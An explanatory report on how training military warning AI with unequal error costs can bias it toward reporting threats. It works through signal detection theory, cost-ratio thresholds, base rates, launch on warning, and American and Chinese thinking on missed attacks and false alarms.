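# Threat Bias in Military Warning AI Trained with Unequal Error Costs

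## What warning systems do and the two errors they can make

A military warning system collects data from sensors or intelligence sources and reports whether an attack is under way or about to begin. The best-known systems watch for ballistic missiles with nuclear warheads. Others watch for aircraft, drones and shorter-range missiles over a battlefield, or look for signs of an attack in satellite images, intercepted messages and agents' reports. Any of these systems can fail to report a real attack (a missed detection) or report an attack that is not happening (a false alarm).

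Military warning systems are starting to use machine learning, in which software works out its own rules from past examples. Whoever trains the software has to decide how heavily to penalise each error. A country may not survive a missed attack, so it seems natural to penalise misses far more heavily than false alarms. However, this training may produce systems that report attacks when there are none, and two nuclear powers with such systems could frighten each other into a war.

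### From a launch to a decision

If Russia launched a long-range missile from a silo, infrared satellites would detect the heat of its exhaust. For more than fifty years, the United States used the Defense Support Program for this, a series of 23 satellites that began in 1970. The Space Force retired the last two in September 2026, as Albon (2026) reported in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, and is about to start fielding a new generation. The old satellites also detected forest fires and volcanic eruptions, because infrared sensors register heat whatever its source. A person or a computer then has to decide what produced it.

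The fullest public description of that line is a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. The Nautilus Institute obtained a redacted copy under the Freedom of Information Act. Its director, Hayes (2026), warns in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* that newer procedures may have replaced some of the instruction but thinks the basic design still holds. The instruction divides warning into three jobs. Detection means picking out a launch from a background of aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. Discrimination means working out from the object's direction and location whether it threatens anyone who matters to the United States. Notification means passing the result to command centres, by voice or from computer to computer. Each job has its own rate of "anomalous" reports, which operators can adjust, but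 the drafters concede that it can never reach zero.

As the missile climbs, ground radars in places such as Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and England can detect it. Operators want two physically different kinds of sensor to detect the same event before they treat it as a serious threat, a practice the military calls dual phenomenology. This helps because sunlight can cause a false detection in an infrared camera without affecting a radar. But radar confirmation takes time, because the missile must first rise above the radar's horizon.

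Then people assess the warning. Welna (2017), reporting with the help of Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote that an early-warning team in Colorado has three minutes to decide whether the missile is real. The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defense command, validates the warning and characterises the attack. Officers confer in what the instruction calls a National Event conference and a National Threat conference, and the warning goes to the President. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) put the flight time at around 30 minutes for missiles from Russian territory and about half that for missiles from submarines near the American coast. Analysts estimate that, after the mechanical and administrative steps, the President has less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide.

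The deadline exists because of launch on warning, the option to fire nuclear weapons on sensor evidence of an attack, before any warhead lands. Blair told Welna that the system's designers built it for "very rapid reaction to bypass almost everyone". Congress was uneasy enough about the time pressure to order a study of ways to give the President more time. Chambers, Warden and colleagues list a launch on false warning among the fears behind the request in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*.

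A false alarm that starts in the software still has to get past a second sensor, a warning crew and NORAD. But if the software discards the signal from a real missile early, that signal may not be checked again unless another sensor detects the missile independently. Engineers who build the early screening stages therefore have a legitimate reason to fear missed detections more than false alarms.

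### Air defence and intelligence analysis

Crews who defend troops or cities against shorter-range missiles have even less time, and their commanders openly prefer false alarms to missed attacks. The 2011 instruction describes a policy of "assured" warning for the theatre (a region of military operations), under which crews report as fast as they can, "accepting the increased likelihood of false event reports". For nuclear attack on North America, however, the same instruction requires warning to be unambiguous, and Hayes reads this as a deliberate attempt to keep false positives out of nuclear decisions.

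A false alarm in air defence can kill people and waste scarce interceptors. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, recalls that American Patriot batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 with human operators in the loop. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, describes the interceptor shortage as one reason armed forces want AI to help crews decide what to shoot at, and notes that Northrop Grumman and BAE have each teamed up with an AI company for missile defence.

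Intelligence analysts try to judge hours, days or weeks ahead whether another state is preparing to attack. They have more time than a missile-warning crew, but no instrument can show them that a state doesn't intend to attack, the way radar can show that a missile is not there. AI is already used in related work. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the US military used it to analyse intelligence and identify targets in the 2026 war against Iran.

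### Base rates, threat scores and loss functions

The difficulty of screening depends heavily on the base rate, the share of screened events that are real attacks. Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, or about nine an hour, according to Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*. About 1,200 events are false for every real one, which leaves roughly five real events a month.

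In these figures, "real" means any actual missile, including tests and launches in other countries' wars. The archive contains no nuclear missile attacks on the United States. The 1,200 are false tracks, which operators mostly dismiss at their consoles. The false alarms that matter for war and peace are the ones operators report as attacks.

A machine-learning classifier uses the features of a track, such as speed, altitude and motion, to compute a threat score between 0 and 1 for the hypothesis that the track is an attack (or, at this early stage, a real missile). The system raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more real attacks but also causes more false alarms. The right threshold depends on how much harm each error does, and the next section derives the formula for it.

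The model learns its scores through a loss function, a formula that turns each error in training into a penalty. The software scores thousands of past examples, adds up the penalties and adjusts itself to reduce the total. One common loss function takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. If the model gives a real missile a score of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1; if it gives the same missile 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3. A false track with a score of 0.9 also draws a penalty of about 2.3, because the model gave the right answer a probability of only 0.1, so the two errors count equally.

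A weighted loss changes this by multiplying the penalty on one class of examples. With a weight of 100 on real missiles, the penalty for the badly scored missile rises to 230, while the penalty for the badly scored false track stays at 2.3. If developers base the weight on a judgement about consequences, it expresses the cost ratio, R, which is the cost of a missed detection divided by the cost of a false alarm.

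Developers can also weight errors unequally because real tracks are rare. With 1,200 false tracks for each real one, a model that labels every track false is right 99.9 per cent of the time but useless, because it misses every real one. Giving extra weight to the rare class is a standard way to prevent this. A heavy weight in a warning system would therefore not prove that anyone meant to bias it toward reporting threats.

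### Where AI stands in late 2026

American early warning is still what Agahi calls semi-automated: software detects and tracks, and human operators interpret. But the software is changing quickly. In September 2025 the squadron that runs missile warning from Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado accepted new processing software from the FORGE programme, which Space Operations Command says is faster and more accurate. Its developer, SciTec (2025), says that it has "AI/ML throughout the stack" and lets crews detect "more and stealthier threats sooner". If that is right, some machine learning is already in operational use. SciTec's parent company, Firefly Aerospace (2026), announced that SciTec won a further contract in May 2026, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, to put deep learning on small processors for detecting and tracking targets.

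John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman, told the defence news site C4ISRNET in January 2024 that space sensors produce more false tracks as they become more sensitive. His company was then building False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, software to help the Space Force deal with this problem. The idea had won $3 million in an internal Space Force competition. Sodders reported that in a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the software cut false tracks by 80 per cent "without discarding any real-world events". At that rate, an operator would face about 240 false tracks for each real one instead of 1,200. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems* page gives the cut as 70 per cent, which would leave 360.

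The clean record on real events is weaker evidence than it seems, because Sodders does not say how many of the tracks were real. If the sample had the same mix as the monthly traffic, only about 83 were, and a filter that misses 3.5 per cent of real missiles would still have a one-in-twenty chance of catching all 83. It is also unclear whether the software ever entered service. The Space Force planned to accept it by early 2025, but there seems to be no public confirmation that it did. Northrop Grumman still calls the software a "concept" on its page, and Agahi, writing in November 2026, cited only the development work of 2024.

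The most ambitious recent project is at an earlier stage. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for a tool to combine video, satellite imagery, radar and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* request calls for "confidence-scored alerts" that can support an analyst who reviews each alert, a human who supervises and can step in, or an automated workflow. The tool must also feed command-and-control software directly. Data must reach the display within five seconds of arrival, and preferably within two. That limit applies to the software's processing, not the human decision, so faster processing could in principle give people more time to think, although an automated workflow may not involve them at all.

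Claims about AI further up the chain rely more on inference. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, expect AI to enter nuclear command mainly through strategic warning and decision support, where it would combine sensors "to reduce false positives and accelerate threat confirmation". They infer this from official hints and priorities. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, had called AI "central" to modernising the system but insisted that humans would make the final decision on nuclear use.

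### What is public about training

Northrop Grumman says that its false-track software draws on archived real and false tracks from the current infrared satellites. Stengel added that developers would include new foreign weapons in the training scenarios as they appear. DIU wants vendors to document their models and their training and test data for the government, and it favours vendors who can generate synthetic data. Synthetic data may be hard to avoid because, as Messmer points out, hardly any data from nuclear crises exist.

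None of these organisations has published a loss function or a cost ratio for a warning system, and the loss functions of fielded systems are not publicly known. DIU's request does not set separate limits for missed detections and false alarms, or define what a confidence score of, say, 0.8 should mean. The closest evidence is Stengel's stated aim that no real missile should be put in the wrong category. That is a strong preference for false alarms over missed detections, but engineers could meet it by weighting the loss, by training normally and then setting a low threshold, or by sending every doubtful track to a person, which is the method Stengel described.

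### The argument in five steps

The case against training warning systems with unequal error costs runs as follows:

1. Military planners hold that a missed attack costs far more than a false alarm.
2. Developers build that cost ratio into training, through a heavier penalty on missed detections.
3. The resulting model overstates threats: it gives higher scores to the hypothesis of an attack than the evidence supports.
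4. The overstated scores lead to more false alarms in practice.
5. The false alarms prompt military steps that the other side takes for preparations to attack, and it responds in kind.

These claims are of different kinds, and evidence for one does little to support the next. Whether a missed attack is the worse error depends on strategy and values, and Strategic Command's two standards suggest that the answer varies with the setting. Anyone, even without a security clearance, can use mathematics and experiments to check how a weighted loss changes a model's scores. The number of false alarms that reach a leader also depends on the threshold, the second sensor and the crew, and what happens after that depends on a foreign government.

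Even a model with well-calibrated scores will produce many false alarms if its operators set the threshold low enough, and they may be right to do so. A warning system with no learned model can also raise a false alarm, as the Soviet one did in 1983 when it mistook sunlight for missiles. If false alarms come mainly from thresholds or faulty sensors, changing the loss function will not remove them.

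## When a low alarm threshold is correct and when it is bias

Signal detection theory is the mathematics of telling a signal from noise when the two can look alike. It gives an exact rule for how low an alarm threshold should be, given the probability of an attack and the costs of a false alarm and a missed attack. Analysts can use this rule to work out when frequent false alarms are worth accepting to catch attacks and when they point to a fault in the system.

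The psychologist John Swets borrowed the idea behind the theory from radar experts of the Second World War, according to *John Swets*, an award citation from the Association for Psychological Science. In the 1950s, Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote mathematical papers on ideal signal detectors at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group. According to Acoustics Today (2021), Spike Tanner then applied their work to psychophysics, the study of how people perceive sights and sounds, and Swets and David Green built it into a general theory. Later authors usually cite Green and Swets's 1966 book.

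### Two overlapping distributions

Suppose a warning system reduces its data on each event to one number, the strength of the evidence for an attack. Attacks usually produce higher numbers than harmless events, but the two ranges overlap because sunlight on a cloud can look hot and a real missile can look faint. A number in the overlap could come from either kind of event, so some errors there are unavoidable.

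*Signal Detection Theory*, by Landy, describes the standard model, in which the evidence forms two bell curves of the same width, one when a threat is present and one when it is not. Sensitivity, or d-prime, is the distance between the two peaks divided by the standard deviation, which measures the curves' width. Better sensors or software move the curves further apart. The alarm threshold is a separate choice, a point on the evidence scale that operators can move without changing the sensors.

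Moving the alarm threshold always trades one error against the other. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) lists "Is that plane intending to attack this ship?" among its yes-or-no diagnoses and illustrates the trade with mammograms. In its example, a radiologist who acts on any probability of cancer above 5 per cent finds 80 per cent of cancers and wrongly alarms 20 per cent of healthy women. With a threshold of 2 per cent, the radiologist finds 95 per cent of cancers but wrongly alarms half of the healthy women. The radiologist is no better at reading X-rays than before. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves the radiologist to another point on the same curve, and only greater sensitivity raises the curve.

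The same arithmetic gives worse results for a warning system, because attacks are so rare. Suppose an invented system with a d-prime of 4 screens 100,000 events for each real attack. If its operators put the threshold halfway between the two peaks, it catches 97.7 per cent of attacks and raises an alarm for only 2.3 per cent of harmless events, but that still means about 2,300 false alarms for every attack.

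### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

To find the best threshold, count a false alarm as one unit of cost and a missed detection as R units, and let p be the probability of an attack given the evidence. If the system raises an alarm, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is 1 − p. If it stays silent, the expected cost is pR. The alarm is the cheaper choice when pR is at least 1 − p, which rearranges to:

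p ≥ 1/(1 + R)

If the two errors are equally bad (R = 1), the system should raise an alarm at a probability of 50 per cent or more. If a missed detection is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, it should raise one at about 0.1 per cent. By the same formula, the 5 per cent mammogram threshold is right if a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and the 2 per cent threshold is right if it is 49 times as bad.

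*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) proves the same rule for any calibrated classifier. It also shows that judging a classifier by accuracy, the share of answers it gets right, assumes that R is 1, which weights both kinds of error equally. In its survey of papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024, accuracy was the most common measure at two. A charge of bias therefore can't treat equal weighting as a neutral default. For a system that watches for attacks, R = 1 is a strong assumption that few military planners would accept.

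The rule only works if p is well calibrated. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) explains calibration with weather forecasts. When a calibrated forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 80 per cent of the time. If operators revise the error costs, they can simply move the threshold when the probabilities are calibrated, but when they are poorly calibrated, operators have to search for a new threshold by trial on past data.

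A version of the rule that works directly on sensor evidence makes the role of the base rate clearer. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a reading is if an attack is under way than if the event is harmless. Peterson, Birdsall and their colleague Fox established in 1954 that the best possible detector computes this ratio, as a later paper on receiver design, *Theory of signal detectability*, recounts. If b is the base rate, the system should raise an alarm when:

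likelihood ratio ≥ (1 − b)/(b × R)

The evidence has to outweigh the odds against an attack, and a higher R reduces how much evidence is required. For two bell curves of equal width, Landy derives the corresponding threshold on the evidence scale as d′/2 + ln(L)/d′, where L is the required likelihood ratio. In the invented system, R = 1 requires a likelihood ratio of 99,999 and puts the threshold at 4.88, in the upper tail of harmless events. R = 1,000 requires a ratio of 100 and puts it at 3.15. The table shows the results for ten million screened events, of which 100 are attacks.

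| R | Alarm at a probability of at least | Threshold on the evidence scale | Attacks reported (of 100) | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4.88 | 19 | 5 | 78% |
| 10 | 9% | 4.30 | 38 | 84 | 31% |
| 100 | 1% | 3.73 | 61 | 970 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.15 | 80 | 8,100 | 1% |

With R = 1, most alarms are real, but the system misses four attacks in five. With R = 1,000, it catches four in five and has a false-alarm rate of only 0.08 per cent, but about 99 of every 100 alarms are false. The total number of errors rises from 86 to more than 8,100. If a missed attack really is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the total cost still falls from about 81,000 units to about 28,000, so a system can be following the best available rule even when nearly all its alarms are false.

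Planners should question the base rate as much as R. At the Space Force's rate of about 6,500 events a month, one attack per 100,000 events would mean an attack about every 15 months. That might be realistic on a battlefield, but not for nuclear war. If the base rate were one in 100 million, or about one attack every 1,300 years, the threshold for R = 1,000 would go back up to 4.88 and the system would again miss four attacks in five. To justify the lower threshold, planners would have to set R at a million. If officials in a crisis think the base rate has risen to one in 1,000, then with R at 1,000 the best threshold drops to the halfway point, and the false-alarm rate rises from 0.08 per cent to 2.3 per cent.

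None of these shifts is bias if the base rate is right. But there have been no nuclear attacks on the United States, so the base rate is somebody's judgement. Landy cites evidence that people choose poorly when base rates are as lopsided as those airport baggage screeners face. Screeners have a strong reason to set a low threshold, because a missed bomb could destroy a plane, and a strong reason to set a high one, because hardly any bags contain bombs.

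The bell curves are also an idealisation, so the numbers show how the threshold works rather than how any real system performs. The figure of five false alarms in ten million events depends on the extreme tail of a curve, and real sensors can produce freak readings, such as those caused by sunlight at an unusual angle, far more often than a bell curve predicts.

### Why most alarms can be false

Evolutionary researchers have made the best-known case for tolerating false alarms, which the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls the smoke detector principle. Manufacturers accept smoke detectors that go off when someone burns the toast because a detector that stays silent in a fire can lead to deaths. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) argues that natural selection has set the body's defences, such as pain, coughing and panic, in the same way.

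In Nesse's example, a noise might be a lion. Running away burns 100 calories and a lion attack is equivalent to losing 10,000, so running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is at least 1 per cent. The formula 1/(1 + R) gives the same threshold. Running burns 100 calories even if the lion is real, so failing to run loses an extra 9,900, and R is 9,900/100, or 99.

Nesse's inference that 99 per cent of responses will be false alarms is a slight overstatement. The figure holds for noises right at the threshold, but some noises are much more lion-like, and they raise the average probability that a lion is there. Likewise, the invented warning system with R = 1,000 raises an alarm at a probability of 0.1 per cent, but about 1 per cent of its alarms are real. False alarms should still vastly outnumber responses to real danger whenever the defence uses few resources, which is Nesse's main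 point. In *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, Nesse admits to having disbelieved the calculations at first because they showed this.

Error management theory applies the same reasoning to human judgement. Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, argue that engineers should build systems to lean towards the less harmful error, even though such systems may make more errors in total, and that minds have evolved to do the same. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of error*, found this logic in fields from animal behaviour to theology. One of their cases, which is very close to military warning, is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 1998 argument that a state does better to overestimate its rivals' aggressive intentions, and to arm in response, than to assume goodwill and risk an attack. Johnson and colleagues class that argument as "narrative logic",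 meaning it came without a mathematical model or an experiment.

This is a serious defence of a low threshold. A critic who proves that 99 per cent of a system's alarms were false still has to show that the designers have the costs or the probabilities wrong before concluding that the system is faulty.

But Nesse applies the smoke detector principle to cases where an unnecessary response does little harm, and military systems may not meet that condition. A false fire alarm wastes a few minutes of a household's time. Unlike a fire, a rival state may well react to a military alert. Johnson and colleagues raise a related problem: when two parties both lean towards the less harmful error, each may exaggerate its bias to compensate for the other's. The harm from a false alarm depends on what follows it, and that harm affects the true value of R.

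Better information can also reduce both errors at once. Nesse notes that it cuts false alarms without any loss of safety, and a second sensor is one way to get it. If a satellite and a radar each had a d-prime of 4 and their errors were independent, combining them optimally would give a d-prime of about 5.7. With R still at 1,000, the combined system would catch 98 attacks in 100 instead of 80, and false alarms would fall from about 8,100 to 1,350, though most of its alarms would still be false.

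### A low threshold needs no false belief

People who run from every rustle might be overestimating the chance of a lion, or they might know exactly how small it is and run anyway. Error management theory tended not to distinguish these two explanations. *The Subtleties of Error Management* (McKay and Efferson, 2010) separates them by defining a behavioural bias as a lopsided pattern of errors in what someone does, and a cognitive bias as beliefs that depart systematically from what the evidence supports. A person can have a behavioural bias without having a cognitive one.

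Their example is a man who minds a missed romance so much more than a rejection that he will approach any woman with at least a 1 per cent chance of accepting him. If he correctly believes that 2 per cent of women would accept him, he approaches all of them and is rejected 98 per cent of the time. He looks deluded, even though his beliefs are accurate. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, make the same point with a gamble that has a 1 per cent chance of paying $10,000 and otherwise costs $1. Anyone who takes it will probably lose a dollar, but it is a very good bet because it returns about $99 on average.

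McKay and Efferson also respond to the claim that it is safer to believe the worst. They agree with other researchers that expecting an approaching object too early is better than expecting it too late, but point out that estimating its arrival time correctly and getting ready early is better still. The caution should be in the action, and adding it to the estimate as well gains nothing.

A warning system can be biased toward threat in its decisions or in its estimates. A decision is threat-biased if the system raises an alarm at a lower probability of attack than the true costs justify. An estimate is threat-biased if the stated probability is higher than the evidence supports. A system can have either bias without the other.

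An accurate version and an inflated version of the invented warning system can raise exactly the same alarms. The accurate version gives correct probabilities and raises an alarm at 0.1 per cent, because its designers set R at 1,000. The inflated version raises an alarm only at a stated probability of 50 per cent, as though R were 1, but it exaggerates the odds of an attack a thousandfold, perhaps because its developers assumed that one event in 100 is an attack instead of one in 100,000. Both catch 80 attacks in 100 and produce about 8,100 false alarms, so an inspector could not tell from a log of alarms which version produced it. McKay and Efferson warn more broadly that many combinations of beliefs and perceived costs can produce identical behaviour.

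The two versions differ in the probability they report. For an event with a true probability of 1 per cent, the accurate version reports 1 per cent and the inflated version reports 91 per cent. The inflation does no harm if the alarm is only used to prompt someone to look, but it could do a great deal of harm if a commander uses the number to decide whether to put bombers in the air.

It is less clear how often real minds inflate their beliefs this way. In an experiment by Efferson and colleagues, unequal error costs did change people's choices, so that they made the costlier error less often and the other more often. The experiment also tried to trigger a suspected cognitive bias, the tendency to see a purposeful agent behind ambiguous events, and found no detectable effect. One null result can't rule out such biases, but it fits the view that costs can change choices without distorting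 beliefs. McKay and Dennett looked for false beliefs that evolution might have favoured for their own sake, and concluded that only positive illusions qualified, such as an inflated view of one's own abilities, and not exaggerated beliefs about danger.

Johnson and colleagues disagree, and their reply is the best argument for building caution into the estimate. Brains have limited time, energy and information, so a crude belief that every stick is a snake may take less effort than carefully calculating odds and consequences. Evolution also has to build on existing cognitive mechanisms. McKay and Efferson accept that biased beliefs could be advantageous under constraints like these, but they want evidence that the constraints are real.

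Most of these limits don't apply to software. A computer can store a probability and a threshold as separate numbers and compare them almost instantly. An engineer might still face a similar constraint if another contractor has set the alarm rule at 50 per cent and refuses to change it. Inflating the score would then be the only way to make the alarm sensitive enough. That is a reason to change the rule, because the inflated score would still overstate the probability of a threat.

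### When a low threshold is bias

A designer who follows the cost rule can still set a bad threshold. *When Should the Fire Alarm Go Off*, an online essay that models alarms for disasters, lists three possible causes: the wrong relative costs, the wrong base rate for the event, or the wrong picture of what evidence the event produces. In a warning system, exaggerating the cost of a missed attack leads to threat-biased decisions, even if every probability is correct. Exaggerating the base rate of attacks, or underestimating how often harmless events look like attacks, leads to a threat-biased estimate. That estimate also biases decisions unless someone raises the threshold to compensate.

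Setting the threshold from the wrong cost ratio can make the total cost much higher. Suppose designers set it for R = 1,000 when a missed attack is only 10 times as bad as a false alarm. The system still produces 8,100 false alarms, and the total cost is about 8,300 units, compared with about 700 at the right threshold. The estimates are perfectly calibrated in both cases, so checking the probabilities would not reveal the mistake, but questioning the assumed costs could.

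Counting the same caution twice, in training and again in the threshold, is worse. Heavily weighted training can produce scores that exaggerate the odds of an attack a thousandfold. If an operator treats those scores as true probabilities and sets the threshold at 0.1 per cent, because a missed attack is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the system will treat an event as an attack even when the true odds are a million to one against. It would catch 99.5 per cent of attacks but also raise about 770,000 false alarms in ten million events, or roughly 7,800 for each attack it caught. Even with R at 1,000, the total cost would be almost 28 times what it needed to be. The developer and the operator would each have made a defensible choice, and neither had to be especially afraid of an attack.

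Another reason not to inflate the probability estimate is that a single alarm can lead to several actions. Swets and colleagues suggest setting two or three thresholds on the same probability when the possible responses differ in severity. A second look at a doubtful track takes an operator a few seconds, so its threshold should be very low. Sending bomber crews to their aircraft has more serious consequences and may be visible to the other side, so it needs a higher threshold. An uninflated probability works for both decisions, but a score inflated to prompt the second look will mislead the person deciding about the bombers, unless that person knows how much it was inflated.

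## Whether a missed attack costs more than a false alarm

Whether a missed attack is worse than a false alarm depends on what people do when the alarm sounds, even if the detector and the evidence are the same. Most military planners hold that the missed attack is worse. It is by far the worse error if the alarm wakes an analyst, but if the alarm sets off a missile launch, a false alarm is probably worse.

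### How the response sets the ratio

For any response, the cost of a missed detection is the extra harm a country suffers in a real attack because it didn't respond. The cost of a false alarm is the harm the response does when there is no attack. Each response therefore has its own R and its own threshold of 1/(1 + R).

An R of 1,000, which sets the threshold at about 0.1 per cent, is easy to defend if the alarm only prompts an analyst to look again. The same ratio might suit an order to disperse bombers to other airfields, where they would be harder to destroy, but R would be lower if a rival noticed the movement and reacted.

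If the alarm triggers a nuclear launch, and launching by mistake is 100 times as bad as failing to launch during a real attack, then R is 1/100 and the threshold is 1/1.01, or about 99 per cent. Nobody can measure how bad these errors are, and someone who thinks they are equally bad would set the threshold at 50 per cent. But to justify launching at a probability of 0.1 per cent, a planner would have to believe that failing to launch is 1,000 times as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake.

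The cost of missing a warning is different from the cost of the attack itself. A nuclear attack might destroy a country, but firing back does not stop the warheads already in flight. An early launch can save the country's own missiles from being destroyed in their silos, and it might destroy weapons the attacker has held back. The cost of not launching is the value of those gains, which could be small if the country has other forces left.

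A launch needs much more evidence, as the invented warning system with a d-prime of 4 shows. If R is 1/100 instead of 1,000, the required likelihood ratio rises from 100 to about ten million, and the system would catch only 2 attacks in 100 instead of 80. With a second, independent sensor of the same quality, it would catch about half. A mass attack would produce many tracks at once, which would be much stronger evidence unless a single fault could produce them all.

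Strategic Command's separate standards for theatre and nuclear warning imply very different cost ratios. Yet Hayes notes that the same infrared satellites and Colorado control station supply both kinds of warning, over two separate networks. If developers trained the shared software with the theatre crews' ratio, that ratio would also affect the warnings nuclear commanders receive.

### Why planners fear missed attacks

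Crews who protect troops from short-range missiles have good reason to worry about missed attacks, because a soldier who gets no warning may die, whereas taking cover for a false alarm wastes a few minutes. According to Hayes, theatre warning exists mainly for passive defence, such as getting people under cover, although it also helps crews shoot missiles down and attack launchers.

An interceptor crew has a harder choice. If a missile is seconds away, the crew has no time to collect more evidence, and hesitating has the same result as deciding not to fire. But a mistaken shot does more harm than a needless trip to a shelter, so R is lower for the interceptor than for the shelter warning.

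Nuclear planners worry about losing the ability to retaliate. A decapitation strike, which targets a country's leaders and command centres, could leave nobody able to order a response.

The United States built SAGE, a network of 24 computerised command centres for defence against Soviet bombers, at about three times the cost of the Manhattan Project. According to Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, the US Air Force concluded in the 1960s that the Soviet Union's new long-range missiles could destroy SAGE long before the first bomber crossed the Arctic Circle.

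Missiles in silos can be just as exposed. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, models an American attack on China's silos in 2035. It estimates that no more than two or three missiles would survive, even if China filled its new silo fields with missiles that already carried warheads. The paper notes that China had only three early-warning satellites in orbit. The estimate covers only silos, so it excludes any missiles that survived on trucks or submarines. Still, a country with most of its deterrent in silos like these could lose nearly everything it would retaliate with if its warning system missed an attack.

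This vulnerability justifies low thresholds for protective steps more readily than for a launch, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile if the warning turns out to be false. Crews can move mobile launchers out of their garrisons, and a president can board an aircraft and land again after a false alarm. The United States has two airborne command posts to back up its fixed centres in the Pentagon and Nebraska, according to Falcone's *Machine Learning Systems in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Architecture* (2019).

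### Launch on warning and the option to wait

A country with vulnerable silos can also plan to launch on warning. The best argument for this is that it deters attack, because an enemy who expects to hit empty silos has less to gain. But that benefit comes before any alarm. Once an alarm sounds, either deterrence has failed or the alarm is false, and the person deciding has to weigh the missiles a launch would save against the risk of starting a war.

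A country gains less from launching early when it expects more of its force to survive. Suppose losing the whole force would be as bad as launching by mistake. If the enemy could destroy all of it, R for a launch is 1 and the threshold is 50 per cent. If nine-tenths would survive, R falls to 0.1 and the threshold rises to 91 per cent. If 99 per cent would survive, the threshold is 99 per cent. Submarines are very hard to find at sea, so a country that keeps enough of them on patrol can wait until warheads land, establish who fired them and still retaliate.

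Sankaran quotes Fred Iklé, a senior Pentagon official in the Reagan administration, as saying that anyone who promised a totally reliable and safe launch-on-warning posture was "a fool".

According to *Is It a Nuke?* (Acton, 2020), only the United States and Russia could launch a nuclear response before incoming weapons detonated in 2020. All other nuclear states had to be ready to retaliate after an attack had landed. Acton infers that mistaking a conventional missile in flight for a nuclear one could cause escalation only in a conflict involving the United States or Russia.

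China is working towards the same capability, which American officials call early warning counterstrike. In its 2025 report on China's armed forces, the Pentagon judged that China "probably made progress" on it in 2024 and would keep training for it through the decade (quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*). The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, wrote in June 2025 that this shift gives Beijing more reason to use AI to process warning data.

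AI could also weaken the case for waiting. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that a country could lose confidence in its ability to retaliate if an adversary's AI could reliably find its submarines. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) says that a state that fears falling behind may adopt launch on warning.

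*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) describes a 2018 report in which researchers at Tsinghua University raised this problem. They thought AI could upset the balance between major powers just by making retaliation less credible, even if retaliation remained possible. They feared that leaders would have to choose between attacking too early and losing the war. But they also listed ways to protect the forces themselves, such as stronger silos, deception and attacks on the enemy's detection equipment. Each would make a missed warning less damaging and so reduce the pressure to launch early.

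### What Chinese writers say about the two errors

In 2018 Lora Saalman, a specialist in Chinese nuclear policy, published an analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. According to the summary in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026), the writers, unlike American military analysts, were mainly concerned with solving the problem of false negatives.

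In this study, a false negative includes more than a sensor's failure to detect a missile. In the EastWest Institute interview *Lora Saalman on How Artificial Intelligence Will Impact China's Nuclear Strategy* (2018), Saalman explained that the idea rests on a fear of failing to anticipate an attack or respond quickly enough. New foreign technology could catch China off guard in this sense even if every radar worked. Saalman added that Chinese planners also recognise the danger of false positives, especially from false data entering their systems, and that this partly explains China's interest in quantum encryption.

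The study is good evidence of what Chinese technical writers paid attention to, but it doesn't provide a cost ratio. Engineers may write more about missed attacks because they find them the harder technical problem, and people who write journal articles don't usually decide when to launch missiles. The concern about missed attacks may also have been reasonable. China had a much smaller arsenal than the United States and doubted that its weapons would survive a first strike, so missing an attack was more dangerous for China.

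Later Chinese work deals directly with false alarms. Richter and Tom cite studies from 2019 and 2020 on what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them, by researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy and elsewhere in the military. In 2021 a writer in the *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, warned in 2024 that false alarms become more likely when all the major powers raise their nuclear readiness.

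Apart from limits on automation, nearly all the specific safeguards in this literature are technical. Richter and Tom infer that the military wants fewer false alarms but doesn't want political or procedural checks that would slow its response. One director at a Rocket Force research academy won praise for removing security measures that had slowed command and control. In detection theory terms, the researchers are sensibly trying to raise sensitivity rather than the threshold.

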